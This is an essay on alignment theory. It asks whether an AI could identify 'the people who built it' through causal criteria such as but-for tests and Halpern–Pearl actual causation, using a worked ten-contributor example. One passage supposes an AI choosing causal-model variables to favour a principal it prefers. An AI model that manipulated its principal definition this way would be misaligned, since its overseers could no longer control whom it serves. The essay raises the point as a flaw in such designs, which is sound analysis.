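# Identifying an AI's Creators from Its Causal History

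## Why an AI might have to work out who made it

The principal of an AI is the person or group whose wishes or interests the AI should serve. Work on AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people want, mostly assumes that the principal is already known. A few proposals leave the AI to find out. The designers supply a description, such as "the people who built you", and the AI uses its knowledge of its own past to work out who fits. In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA protocol, for example, the AI looks for its makers.

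People use such descriptions easily in everyday speech. Asked who built a well-known AI, they will name a company, or a team and the person who led it. Defining the phrase for a machine is harder. "The people who caused the AI to exist" is too broad, because it covers the engineers, the investors, the workers who made the chips, the parents of all these people, and farmers who died five thousand years ago. The builders, meaning the people whom ordinary speakers would say made the AI, are a tiny fraction of that group. So the description needs a criterion, a rule that separates the builders from everyone else in the AI's past. A rule can go wrong by over-inclusion, counting people who are not builders, or by under-inclusion, leaving out people who are, and either error would lead the AI to act on the wishes of the wrong people.

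### Why not a list of names

Designers could instead give the AI a list of its creators' names. If they can check whom the AI takes each name to refer to, a list is simpler than a description and probably safer. But something has to connect each name with a person. An AI that has learned its own picture of the world from data may not represent people in any form its designers can find, so they may be unable to point to the right person in it. They would then have to rely on a description, and "the person called J. Smith" is a poor one because many people can share a name.

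Lists also go stale as people join and leave, and a rival who gets at the file can put in other names. The AI's history is harder to edit, because whoever typed the code typed it, whatever the file now contains. (This protection has limits. A rival who rewrites enough of the AI may have become one of its builders.)

A description can also cover people its author doesn't know about. The designers of a large AI may never have heard of some of the people who helped make it, so they couldn't list them all.

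Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, uses a reference of this kind, called an "anchor". A programmer who thinks something is a good idea, but is not sure of all the reasons, marks the judgment as an anchor. The anchor refers to whatever was going on in the programmer's head at that place and time. To find out what that was, the AI can ask probing questions or reason from what it knows about humans; in theory, a superintelligent successor could scan the programmer's brain. The reference works even if nobody wrote the reasons down, because what happened in the programmer's head is a physical fact. Yudkowsky warns that the AI has to look for the causes that really were in the programmer's mind, and not settle on just any line of reasoning that reaches the same conclusion.

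"Whoever built you" has the same structure. It refers to people through a past event, and the designers need not know who all of them are. The same warning applies, since an AI could settle on a convenient set of makers just as it could settle on a convenient set of reasons. Neither kind of reference helps once the AI suspects that its programmers are lying or deluded. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI treats everything they tell it as sensory data from a common source, so it would suspect their anchors too, and "whoever built you" as much as a list of names. The parallel doesn't imply that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to serve its programmers, since the book's ideal is an AI that acts well even if all of them are mistaken about what acting well is. An anchor has an advantage over "whoever built you" because it points to one person making one decision at one moment, whereas the building of an AI has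 no such clear boundaries.

### The AI's past light cone

Yudkowsky encountered this difficulty in the same book, while discussing where an AI's goals come from. He adopts what he calls the physicalist perspective, which ignores whether things are true or desirable and considers only cause and effect. On this view, the complete causal explanation of an event is its past light cone, which consists of all the events that could have influenced it, given that influence travels no faster than light. A reader's past light cone contains the whole Earth as of an eighth of a second ago, the Sun as of about eight minutes ago, and the Centauri system as of about four years ago.

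For an AI, the cone starts with the Big Bang. Stars form, and one of them ends up with planets. A chemical begins to copy itself, evolution follows, nervous systems appear, and eventually some creature imagines a Friendly AI and builds it. The AI's final state of mind comes from its initial state, which comes from the programmers' keystrokes, which come from their mental model of the design. The programmers could do this work only because others chose to fund and support them. The project also succeeded only because outsiders who could have interfered left it alone and no asteroid hit the Earth.

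Yudkowsky then notes that the AI would not exist if the asteroid had hit, but that its specific content "does not seem to be dependent on such events". The design of its goal system probably comes almost wholly from the programming team. The asteroid's miss therefore helps explain why the AI exists, but explains next to nothing about why it has the goals it has, and this difference bears directly on who the builders are.

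This is promising, but Yudkowsky only mentions it in passing. He hedges it, offers no way to measure dependence of content, and pictures a team typing an AI's goals in at the keyboard. The contrast also blurs further back in the causal chain. The programmers' decisions come from their personal philosophies, and those come from the psychology that all humans share, from individual ability, and from everything the programmers absorbed between infancy and adulthood, so teachers, parents and favorite authors count as influences again. Yudkowsky then promises to trace the development of his own philosophy in detail, but retracts the promise in the next sentence with "Just kidding."

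### How many people the history contains

Even the most recent part of an AI's causal history can involve thousands of people. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of its models, lists 3,295 authors from across the company, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*, which quotes Ars Technica. They include the people who developed the model's architecture, those who tested it for safety, and operations staff. Unlike in many fields, the order of the names gives no idea of who did most. The report describes the order as random, and the machine learning researcher David Ha noticed that the initials of the first 43 names contained a hidden message. *Gemini 2.5* separately thanks Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, for a set-up in which Gemini plays Pokémon. It is doubtful that an ordinary speaker would say all 3,295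 people made Gemini, and the list doesn't show which of them to count as its makers.

Many companies also help make the hardware. NVIDIA says the supply chain for Vera Rubin, its 2026 system for training and running AI, includes 300 partners and more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. It counts 150 of those partners in Taiwan. Each supplier has its own suppliers. Chip factories, for example, need machines from companies such as ASML, whose lithography equipment prints circuits onto silicon. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* says the company has 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees.

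In the broadest sense, the people who could have influenced an AI include practically everyone who has ever lived. Light crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so anyone born before the last moment or so lies in the past light cone of an AI switched on today. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022. The estimate is rough because no demographic data exist for more than 99 percent of human existence. The calculation begins with two people in 190,000 B.C., assumes steady growth between benchmark dates and applies a guessed birth rate to each period. The bureau thinks the result may be somewhat low, but an error of a factor of two in either direction would not change the problem of finding the builders.

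Most of those 117 billion people arguably had little to do with any AI, and lying in the light cone is a weak connection. Ancestry is a stronger one, because an engineer whose great-grandmother had died childless would never have lived. But ancestors are also very numerous and shared by everybody.

A person has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and the number of ancestral lines keeps doubling until it exceeds the number of people who were alive, so some people must appear on more than one line. In 1999 the statistician Joseph Chang proved that if people in a population of size N paired off at random, the most recent common ancestor of the entire population would have lived about log₂ N generations ago. Olson explains in *Research on Ancestry* that this is 20 generations, or roughly 500 years, for a million people, and 30 generations for a billion. Anyone who lived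 about 1.77 times as many generations ago and has living descendants would be an ancestor of the whole population.

Real people mostly have children with people who live nearby and speak the same language, rather than pairing off at random. Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Chang dealt with this in a 2004 paper in *Nature*, using the mathematics of loosely connected groups and a computer simulation of realistically sized populations over thousands of years. They found that occasional migration between groups was enough to keep the dates recent. The last common ancestor of everyone alive probably lived no earlier than 1400 B.C. and possibly as late as A.D. 55, according to Scientific American's *Humans Are All More Closely Related Than We Commonly Think*. Rohde calculated that before some date between 5300 and 2200 B.C., each person was an ancestor of either everyone now alive or no one. For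 people with recent European ancestry, researchers using genomic data put the corresponding date at around A.D. 1000.

These dates depend on how often people moved between regions, which the 2004 paper described as very poorly known. In *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, the anthropologist Hawks judges the paper's migration figures "probably conservative", because ancient DNA and the genomes of living people show far more movement across continents and seas in the last few thousand years than geneticists could detect in 2004. More migration would make the shared ancestors more recent. The hardest case is Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia about 12,000 years ago. There is no evidence that anyone crossed after that until European ships arrived. This isolation no longer affects the dates, because every living descendant of the Aboriginal Tasmanians also has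 British or other ancestors.

PRB's table has about nine billion births before 8000 B.C., earlier than any of Rohde's dates. On those figures, each of these nine billion people is an ancestor of either every AI engineer now alive or none of them. A great many must be ancestors of none, because life expectancy at birth was probably about ten years for most of human history, but the rest are ancestors of every AI team alike.

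Ancestry also offers a parallel to Yudkowsky's contrast between an AI's existence and its content, because a person can owe their existence to an ancestor without inheriting any of that ancestor's DNA. All of a person's ancestors eleven generations back had to have children for that person to exist, but the person carries genes from fewer than half of them, according to the geneticist Graham Coop's calculations in Scientific American. Hawks thinks it very likely that most living people have no DNA from humanity's most recent common ancestor.

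### But-for causes and causal models

A light cone contains only what happened, with no information about what would have happened otherwise. Yudkowsky distinguishes historical dependency from sensitivity. Suppose two teams with different starting designs would have converged on the same AI. The finished AI depends historically on the team that built it, but it isn't sensitive to which team that was, because the other would have produced the same thing. The physicalist perspective covers only historical dependency, and every event in the light cone is equally part of history. Most attempts to sort the events therefore start with the question of what would have followed if one of them had been different.

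The simplest version is the but-for cause, a factor without which the effect would not have happened. The engineer's great-grandmother and the asteroid's miss are both but-for causes of the engineer.

Considering several factors at once requires a record of what depends on what. A structural causal model records this with a set of variables and equations that give the values of some in terms of others. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model and represent background circumstances that the modeler takes as given. Endogenous variables get their values from the equations, and candidate causes normally come from among them.

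The equations have a direction, which matters when we intervene on a variable. Intervening means setting the variable to some value regardless of its own equation, leaving all the other equations as they were, and recomputing whatever depends on it. This differs from learning the variable's value. The author list of a report depends on who did the work, so a missing name is evidence that the person did not take part. But deleting a name by hand does not change who did the work, because the arrow in the model runs from the work to the list. A factor is a but-for cause if intervening to remove it, and changing nothing else by hand, removes the effect.

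### The running example

A model with ten contributors is enough to show where the criteria succeed and fail. Each contributor has a variable that equals 1 if that contributor did its part and 0 if not.

| Variable | Equals 1 if | Needed for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | a common ancestor of the team had children | yes |
| C | a chip plant delivered | yes |
| L | the project lead approved | yes |
| I1, I2 | the investor in question paid | at least one of the two |
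| E1 to E5 | the engineer in question worked | at least three of the five |

One more variable, B, equals 1 if the AI exists. Its equation is:

B = 1 if A = 1, C = 1, L = 1, I1 + I2 ≥ 1 and E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5 ≥ 3; otherwise B = 0.

The exogenous variables are the circumstances behind each contribution, such as whatever led an engineer to take the job. Each of the ten contributor variables takes the value of its own exogenous variable. In the actual case, all ten contributors did their part. The AI had two investors but needed only one, and five engineers but needed only three.

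Ten variables with two values each allow 1,024 combinations. The AI exists in 48 of them, because A, C and L must all be 1, and there are three acceptable settings for the investors and sixteen for the engineers.

By the but-for criterion, the ancestor (A), the chip plant (C) and the project lead (L) are each causes of the AI, because setting any one of these variables to 0 means the AI doesn't exist. None of the five engineers who wrote the AI is a but-for cause, because setting any one engineer's variable to 0 leaves four, which is more than enough to build it. Neither investor is a but-for cause either, because if one is removed, the other still pays.

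Part of this result comes from the spare engineers and the spare investor, and a better definition of cause may fix that part. The rest is harder to fix, because A, C and L enter the equation for B in exactly the same way, so swapping their labels would not change it. Any criterion based only on which combinations of contributions produce the AI must therefore treat the ancestor, the chip plant and the lead alike. If we add a variable for a stranger who could have sabotaged the project but did not, and require it to equal 1, the stranger's position in the equation is also identical to the lead's. To keep the lead and exclude the ancestor, we need some further fact about them.

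### Four tests for a criterion

A satisfactory criterion for the builders should do four things:

1. It excludes ancestors and bystanders.
2. It includes the engineers.
3. It gives the same answer when someone describes the same facts differently.
4. It needs no arbitrary threshold.

The four tests don't cover the investors or the chip plant, because ordinary speakers would hesitate over whether to count them. Most would probably count the project lead. A criterion can pass all four tests and still be open to dispute about such cases, but one that includes a Bronze Age farmer or excludes the engineers doesn't capture what "the people who built you" means.

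Redescribing the same project with different variables can change what counts as a but-for cause. If we replace E1 to E5 with a single variable T, which equals 1 if enough engineers worked, then setting T to 0 removes the AI. The engineering team is now a but-for cause, although none of its members was one. We can also choose where the ancestor enters the model. The running example puts A directly into the equation for B, while a more realistic model would have A act through the lead and the engineers, who would not have lived without the ancestor. Removing the ancestor eliminates the AI in both models. But if we intervene so that the ancestor has no children and the whole team still turns up for work, the AI exists in the realistic model and not in the simple one. An AI looking for its builders would use whatever variables it had formed, and its designers might not know what those were.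 If the answer varies with the choice of variables, the designers cannot know in advance whom the AI will serve.

The threshold test concerns rules such as "everyone who contributed in the last ten years" or "everyone with more than a 5 percent share". The requirement of three engineers in the running example is not arbitrary, because it reflects how much work the project took. A ten-year limit has no such basis, and an eleven-year limit would be just as defensible and could include different people. A designer who picks the number is deciding who the principal will be, and could have written down the names instead. The but-for criterion passes this test, since removing a factor either eliminates the AI or does not, but it fails the other three.

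## What Halpern–Pearl actual causation counts as a cause

The but-for criterion leaves out the engineers because the project had two more of them than it needed. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition that handles spare and backup causes. It concerns actual causation, the relation between particular events ("the faulty brakes caused this accident"), not general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Other researchers have since proposed rivals, but according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Halpern and Pearl's definitions remain the most influential account. Their main idea is that an effect may depend on a cause once we hold certain other facts fixed, even if the effect would have happened without it.

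### Three clauses and two rock-throwers

The definition has an original version from 2001, an updated version from 2005 and a modified version, which Halpern (2015) introduced in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Each version has three clauses, AC1 to AC3, and only AC2 differs between them. The modified version is the simplest. Let X stand for one or more endogenous variables, x for the values they actually had, and φ for the effect. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets these clauses:

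- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of other endogenous variables, and there are other values x′ for X, such that φ does not happen if we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2 on its own.

In symbols, AC2 is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. M is the model, u gives the values of the exogenous variables, w gives the actual values of W, and the square brackets contain the interventions. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 rules out causes with irrelevant parts, so if a dropped cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" doesn't count as a further cause.

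In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. Suzy's throw is therefore not a but-for cause, yet most people say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause takes effect before a backup can.

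To tell the two throws apart, the model needs variables for what happened between them and the shattering. Let SH equal 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and let BH equal 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. In the actual case, SH = 1 and BH = 0.

We can now hold BH at its actual value, 0, and remove Suzy's throw. Neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. The same argument fails for Billy because we would have to hold SH at 0, and its actual value is 1. Whichever facts we hold fixed, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle when we remove Billy's throw.

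### The two older versions

The original version is more liberal about what we may hold fixed, since W can take values that it did not actually have. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we can imagine that Billy never threw. But we could just as well imagine that Suzy never threw, and conclude that Billy broke the bottle. The original AC2 therefore has two parts. It divides the endogenous variables into W and the rest, Z, which includes X:

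- AC2(a): For some values x′ and w, φ does not happen if we set X to x′ and W to w.
- AC2(b): If we return X to x and keep W at w, φ happens, and it still happens if we reset any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

Billy's throw fails AC2(b). If Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and we reset BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the original version. One man loads a gun for a second man, who doesn't shoot. A third man loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. The original version counts the first man's loading as a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in the imagined case where the second man shoots and the third does not. The updated version avoids this result by requiring AC2(b) to hold even when only some of the variables in W take their imagined values. If we imagine only that the third man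 doesn't shoot, the second man still doesn't shoot and the prisoner lives, so AC2(b) fails and the first man's loading is not a cause.

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, objects that this change was supported only by examples the old condition got wrong, with no argument for why the new one captures sufficiency. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. The modified version has less to justify because it uses only facts from the actual case and so doesn't need AC2(b).

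### The verdict on the ten contributors

In the running example, the ancestor (A), the chip plant (C) and the project lead (L) are each a cause of the AI under the modified version, with W empty. No single investor or engineer is a cause, because the AI would still exist if we removed one and held the others at their actual values. The two investors' payments are a joint cause, since the AI does not exist if we remove both. Removing any two engineers leaves enough to build the AI, but removing any three does not, so every set of three engineers is a joint cause. There are ten such sets, and each engineer belongs to six of them.

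| Contributor | But-for test | Modified version | Original and updated versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, L | cause | cause | cause |
| I1, I2 | not a cause | part of a joint cause | cause |
| E1 to E5 | not a cause | part of a joint cause | cause |

In the older versions, each engineer alone is a cause, because we may imagine that two of the others were absent, and the AI then depends on that engineer. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both older versions. He also observes that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the modified version, so it is reasonable to count the parts as causes.

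If an AI counts contributors that are causes only jointly with others, all ten qualify. If it counts just the causes that stand alone, only the ancestor, the chip plant and the lead qualify, as under the but-for test. Neither reading includes the lead and the engineers while excluding the ancestor.

Counting parts of causes as causes mostly fixes the under-inclusion of the but-for test, but this depends on the engineers being interchangeable. In one of Halpern's examples, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms were enough to kill them, the modified version counts only the first company as a cause. The second is not even part of a cause, since the first company's pollution was sufficient alone and the second's was not. Likewise, if an AI project needed 80 units of work, and a senior engineer did 100 and a junior engineer did 60,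 the junior engineer would be neither a cause of the AI nor part of one, despite spending months writing it.

### Why the ancestor always counts

Proposition 2.2 of the same paper shows that every but-for cause is an actual cause under all three versions, which is decisive for over-inclusion. To see why, suppose the effect disappears when we change a single variable X. With W empty, AC2 in the modified version and AC2(a) in the older ones require only that some change to X removes the effect, which is what we supposed. AC2(b) requires the effect to survive when X has its actual value and we reset other variables to theirs. It does, because setting variables to the values they already had changes nothing. AC3 holds because a single variable has no smaller part that could satisfy AC2.

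So if the model contains an ancestor without whom the AI would not exist, that ancestor is a cause of the AI, no matter how many generations lie between them or whether the ancestor could have imagined a computer. Halpern and Pearl designed their definition to add causes that the but-for test misses, and its three clauses don't exclude any cause that passes the test. The asteroid's miss poses the same problem if the model has a variable for it.

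### Coarse and fine descriptions of the effect

Everything so far concerns B, the existence of this particular AI. A designer could describe the effect more coarsely, as the existence of some model this capable. Suppose a rival lab was ready to release one if this team failed. We add K, which equals 1 if the rival was ready, R, which equals 1 if the rival released its model, and S, which equals 1 if some model this capable exists:

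R = 1 if K = 1 and B = 0; otherwise R = 0.

S = 1 if B = 1 or R = 1; otherwise S = 0.

In the actual case the team succeeded, so R = 0. None of the ten contributors is now a but-for cause of S, because even without the project lead, the rival would have released its model and S would still equal 1. Halpern and Pearl's definition handles this as it handles Suzy and Billy. We hold R at its actual value, 0, and remove the lead. No model appears, so the lead is a cause again. Any three engineers are again a joint cause, as are the two investors. But the same step also makes the ancestor and the chip plant causes again.

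An ancient ancestor might count as a cause without that step. If Rohde's dates are right, an ancestor of this team who lived eight thousand years ago would also be an ancestor of the rival's staff, so without that person neither lab would have produced an AI. On the coarse description, the ancestor would then pass the but-for test, but none of the people who worked on the AI would.

The finest description has a different problem, because it counts almost everyone as a cause. Suppose the effect is that exactly these weights exist, the weights being the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Any one engineer's absence would almost certainly have changed some of them, so each engineer is a but-for cause and we no longer need Halpern and Pearl's repair. But a bus driver who made an engineer five minutes late could be a but-for cause too. The delay may have changed when a training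 run started, and a small difference early in training can lead to different weights at the end.

The philosopher David Lewis called an event fragile to the extent that it could not have happened at another time or in another manner. If the shattering of the bottle is very fragile, Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of it, since Billy's rock would have produced a different, slightly later shattering. In his 1986 postscripts to "Causation", Lewis declined to solve preemption this way because it counts far too many things as causes. In his example, a man eats a large dinner and then poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison and slightly changes the time and manner of his death, so if the death is extremely fragile, the dinner is one of its causes. The bus driver is a cause of the exact weights in the same way.

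A contributor can also cause an effect described in detail without causing the same effect described more broadly. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives a medical example. Billy has a serious but not fatal illness. A doctor treats him on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not. One dose cures and two would kill. Monday's treatment is a cause of Billy's quick recovery, but not of his being alive on Wednesday, because he would have been alive without it. Similarly, whoever chose the random seed for a training run (the number that fixes its chance elements) may have caused the model's exact weights but not its level of capability, because another seed would have produced different weights but, most likely, an equally capable model.

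Stephen Yablo's proportionality requirement, from "Mental Causation" (1992), is one way to match the cause's level of detail to the effect's. When a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet object, Yablo takes the cause to be that the object was red, not that it was scarlet, because any other shade of red would have had the same effect. In the running example, "at least three engineers worked" is a better candidate for a cause of the AI's existence than "these five engineers worked." This helps with the spare engineers but doesn't distinguish the ancestor from the lead. Both are necessary and neither is close to sufficient without the rest, so proportionality has the same implications for both.

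Jonathan Schaffer's "Contrastive Causation" (2005) makes the alternatives explicit. On this view, it is always one thing rather than another that causes one effect rather than another. The designers could ask what caused this AI to exist rather than an AI with different goals. If the ancestor had had no children, neither AI would exist, so the ancestor's having children does not explain why this one exists rather than the other.

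Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, reach a similar result for a man who dies just before turning 80. If the outcome variable has only the values "dies before 80" and "goes on living", both values presuppose that he was born, so his birth cannot be a cause of his death. But an outcome variable whose values are all different AIs also excludes the project lead and the chip plant, because without them there would have been no AI. It excludes the engineers too if the model records only whether enough of them worked. For the engineers to count as causes, the model needs variables for what each one did. We could add similar variables for the ancestor, since if he had married somebody else, other people would have been born, and they might have built an AI with other goals. The contrast therefore excludes the ancestor and keeps the engineers only if we describe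 the engineers in more detail than him.

### Who drops out

Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes some people. The rival lab in the last example is a preempted backup, like Billy. If we set K to 0, this team's AI still exists, whatever else we hold fixed. The rival's readiness isn't part of any joint cause either. Removing it adds nothing to any set of changes that prevents the team's AI, because we can already hold the rival's non-release fixed. The definition would exclude an engineer on standby whom nobody called for the same reason.

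The updated and modified versions also exclude people whose contribution went unused, such as the man who loaded the gun that nobody fired. In an AI project, this might be a supplier who delivered parts for a design the team abandoned. The original version can count this supplier as a cause of the AI the team built by other means.

The older versions can count people as causes of an outcome they opposed. Jonathan Livengood pointed out that if candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, B's voters are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if we add a third candidate who receives no votes. If eight of A's voters switched to the third candidate, the totals would be 9, 2 and 8. If one of B's voters then switched too, A and the third candidate would tie at 9, so A's victory would depend on that voter staying with B. Under the modified version, B's voters are not causes. An AI that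 used one of the older versions to identify its makers might include board members who had voted against the project.

A bystander is not a cause if the model gives them no chance to interfere, but a person who could have sabotaged the project and didn't is a but-for cause, and Proposition 2.2 applies. Suppose there is also a security guard, and the AI survives if the saboteur stays away or the guard is on duty. In fact, both are true. The AI is lost only if we change both, so under the modified version the saboteur's restraint and the guard's presence form a joint cause, as the two investors' payments do. Halpern discusses an equivalent case in which an assassin decides against poisoning a drink and a bodyguard adds an antidote. He distinguishes it from ordinary joint causes by appealing to what is normal, which is not part of the equations.

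An event can also fail to count as a cause because Halpern and Pearl's definition does not require causation to be transitive. Lewis's 1973 account made it transitive by definition: if one event depends on a second, and the second depends on a third, the third is a cause of the first. In the medical case, Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to do nothing, and the doctor's inaction kept Billy alive because a second dose would have killed him. Yet under Halpern and Pearl's definition, Monday's treatment did not cause Billy to be alive.

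In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, Halpern shows that causation is transitive under certain conditions. In one result, if X is a but-for cause of Y and Y is a but-for cause of Z, then X is a but-for cause of Z provided that every possible value of Y results from some setting of X and every causal path from X to Z passes through Y. Since Y is a but-for cause of Z, some value of Y would have prevented Z. The first condition ensures that some setting of X produces that value, and the second ensures that X can't bring Z about by another path. The medical case violates the second condition, since Monday's dose affects Billy's health directly as well as through Tuesday's doctor.

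Many people who only changed how the AI came about are not causes of it, because they fail the first condition. Suppose the AI would not exist without a certain engineer, and a teacher once persuaded this engineer to study in Zurich instead of Boston. The engineer's studies were necessary for the AI, but no advice from the teacher would have prevented them. So the advice caused the engineer to study in Zurich, but it was not a cause of the AI.

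The ancestor can't be excluded this way. Whether the team's members were ever born is a yes-or-no question, and the ancestor's having children determines the answer. If the ancestor affects the AI only through the team, both conditions hold. Broken chains therefore exclude people who influenced how the team's members lived, but not those who made their existence possible.

### Which variables belong in the model

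All these verdicts are relative to a model. Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that smoking cannot come out as a cause of Sam's lung cancer if the model has no variable for smoking. We could likewise stop the ancestor from counting as a cause by deleting A or moving it into the exogenous background, and the verdicts on the other nine contributors would stay the same.

Adding variables also changes verdicts. The two investors are symmetrical in the running example. Suppose we add a variable F that equals 1 if the second investor pays and the first does not. The project is funded if I1 = 1 or F = 1, which is true in exactly the same cases as before. In the actual case, F = 0. If we hold F at 0 and remove the first investor, the project is not funded, so the first investor is now a cause by itself and the second is not part of any cause. Halpern makes this point with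 a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started. He regards it as a feature, because a modeler who includes only that variable has shown an interest in whether the first factor was at work. But the investors wrote the same checks in both models. If the AI serves whoever is a cause, whether it serves the second investor depends on a variable that someone might add or omit for convenience.

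Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that under the updated definition, whether something counts as a cause can switch infinitely often as we add variables, even if every addition preserves all the relations among the old ones. For example, a night cleaner who has no effect on the AI is not a cause of it. We can then add a variable for a fire, which did not break out, and specify that the AI is lost only if there is a fire and no cleaner to raise the alarm. The cleaner is now a cause, because the AI would depend on the cleaner if there were a fire. Adding another suitable variable makes the cleaner no longer a cause, adding a further one makes the cleaner a cause again, and so on.

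Halpern finds the theorem "somewhat disconcerting" but does not think it matters much in practice, because most variables we have not noticed matter only in very abnormal circumstances, or we would have noticed them. If we assume that it is abnormal for the new variables to depart from their equations, adding more of them never turns a single factor that is not a cause into a cause. Halpern admits that this assumption is strong.

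Even without that assumption, adding variables doesn't help rule out the ancestor if the additions preserve the relations among the old ones. Removing the ancestor still removes the AI in the larger model, so the ancestor is still a cause by Proposition 2.2. More detail can stop an investor from counting as a cause or make a cleaner count as one, but the only way to exclude the ancestor is to leave them out of the model.

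Halpern and Pearl (2005), in the journal version of *Causes and Explanations*, defend this dependence on the model as "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think people who disagree about a cause should debate which model better represents what they care about, as lawyers do in court. Their definition helps in such a debate by making each side's assumptions explicit.

The choice of variables need not be arbitrary either. Halpern and Hitchcock say that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but that once a modeler has chosen one, the world determines which equations are true. They also give reasons for criticizing a choice. A model of preemption needs a variable that shows which candidate was the actual cause, such as the side on which a bullet entered the body. Different variables should not stand for logically related events, like saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly, because we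 could not intervene on them separately. The values of a single variable should exclude one another. A variable also needs enough values to express the differences that matter. If a gentle push sets off an alarm but only a hard one opens the door, a variable that records only whether someone pushed is too crude.

None of these rules forbids a variable for an ancestor. "This person had children" describes a definite event that is logically distinct from the existence of an AI, and its equation is as well founded as the project lead's. The purpose of the inquiry would justify leaving it out. Halpern and Hitchcock mention a car accident for which a traffic engineer blames the road, an educator blames poor driver training, a sociologist points to a nearby pub, and a psychologist points to the driver's breakup. Each answer is reasonable for someone with that interest. A human asking who built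 an AI leaves out Bronze Age farmers because they already understand the question.

An AI looking for its makers cannot use this defense, because its designers gave it the description so that it could find out whom the description refers to. To choose variables as a sensible human would, the AI must already have some grasp of who counts as a builder, so its choice of variables would settle the question that the definition of causation was supposed to settle. There is also no opposing lawyer to object to a convenient model. An AI that would rather serve the second investor could include a variable that favors that investor without making any mathematical error.

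The designers could choose the variables themselves, but that would take most of the work of listing the creators by name. They could instead give the AI a rule, such as treating everything before the project began as background. That rule would exclude the ancestors, but someone would have to justify the cutoff date. Or they could tell the AI to use the most accurate and complete model it can build. That would stop the AI from picking variables to suit itself, but a complete model would include the ancestors, the asteroid and every stranger who could have set fire to the building.

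In the original *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2001) acknowledged that they had heuristics but no general theory for choosing variables or deciding which should be exogenous, and called this an important direction for research. Ten years later, Halpern and Hitchcock still considered making these choices an art. The lack of a theory is tolerable when a person builds the model and other people can challenge it, but it is a serious gap in an instruction that an AI must carry out alone.

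Computation is a lesser obstacle. Halpern shows that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified version is NP-complete, which means a proposed proof of causation is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The older versions fall into complexity classes that computer scientists believe are harder. A program can handle the running example by trying every combination, but a model with thousands of contributors would need shortcuts.

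### New definitions from 2025

Researchers are still revising the definition. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, bases a definition on the use of actual-cause claims to communicate and learn how a system works, rather than on intuitions about test cases. A factor is a cause if the effect depends on it in some suitably simplified version of the model. Simplifying means cutting certain links and leaving undetermined what they would have transmitted. In the bottle example, we can cut the link from Billy's hit to the shattering. The bottle might then have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no permitted simplification makes the shattering depend on it.

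The new definition also repairs a flaw in Beckers's earlier one. When only Billy throws, Suzy's failure to throw rightly did not count as a cause of the shattering under the earlier definition, but adding a variable for whether Suzy's aim was accurate made it count as one. The result for ancestors doesn't change, because the unsimplified model is among the permitted ones and dependence in that model is enough, as it was in 2015.

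*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) removes structural equations from the definition. It counts A as a cause of B if, given some true statement C, B would not have happened but for A. Whether A qualifies therefore depends on which statements we allow as C. If we allow only plain facts about the values of variables, the new definition agrees with the modified one in ordinary causal models. If we also allow the true statement "either Suzy's rock or Billy's rock does not hit", Billy's throw becomes a cause of the shattering. If we allow every either-or statement, anything that happened is a cause of anything else that happened. A designer who uses this definition has to choose the permitted statements as well as the variables.

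Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would disarm. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, running away is a cause of the explosion because Bob could have typed the right code. By the same reasoning, a visitor who walked past an unlocked terminal is a cause of the AI if typing some string of characters would have erased it. One version of Halpern and Pass's generalization avoids this result. It makes the answer depend on what the person would have typed, so a visitor who did not know the string is not a cause. This version gives a worse result if the code has only one digit, since Bob could easily have tried all ten possibilities.

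Halpern and Pass also allow backtracking, in which we suppose that a fact was different and reason back to what would have made it so. Suppose that if Billy had not thrown, it would have been because neither of them felt like throwing. Then the bottle would have stayed whole, so Billy's throw counts as a cause. An AI reasoning this way might conclude that if the office cleaner had not come to work, it would have been because the company had closed, and nobody would have finished the AI. The cleaner would then count as a cause of the AI, as the ancestor already did.

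## Degrees of responsibility, blame and shares of credit

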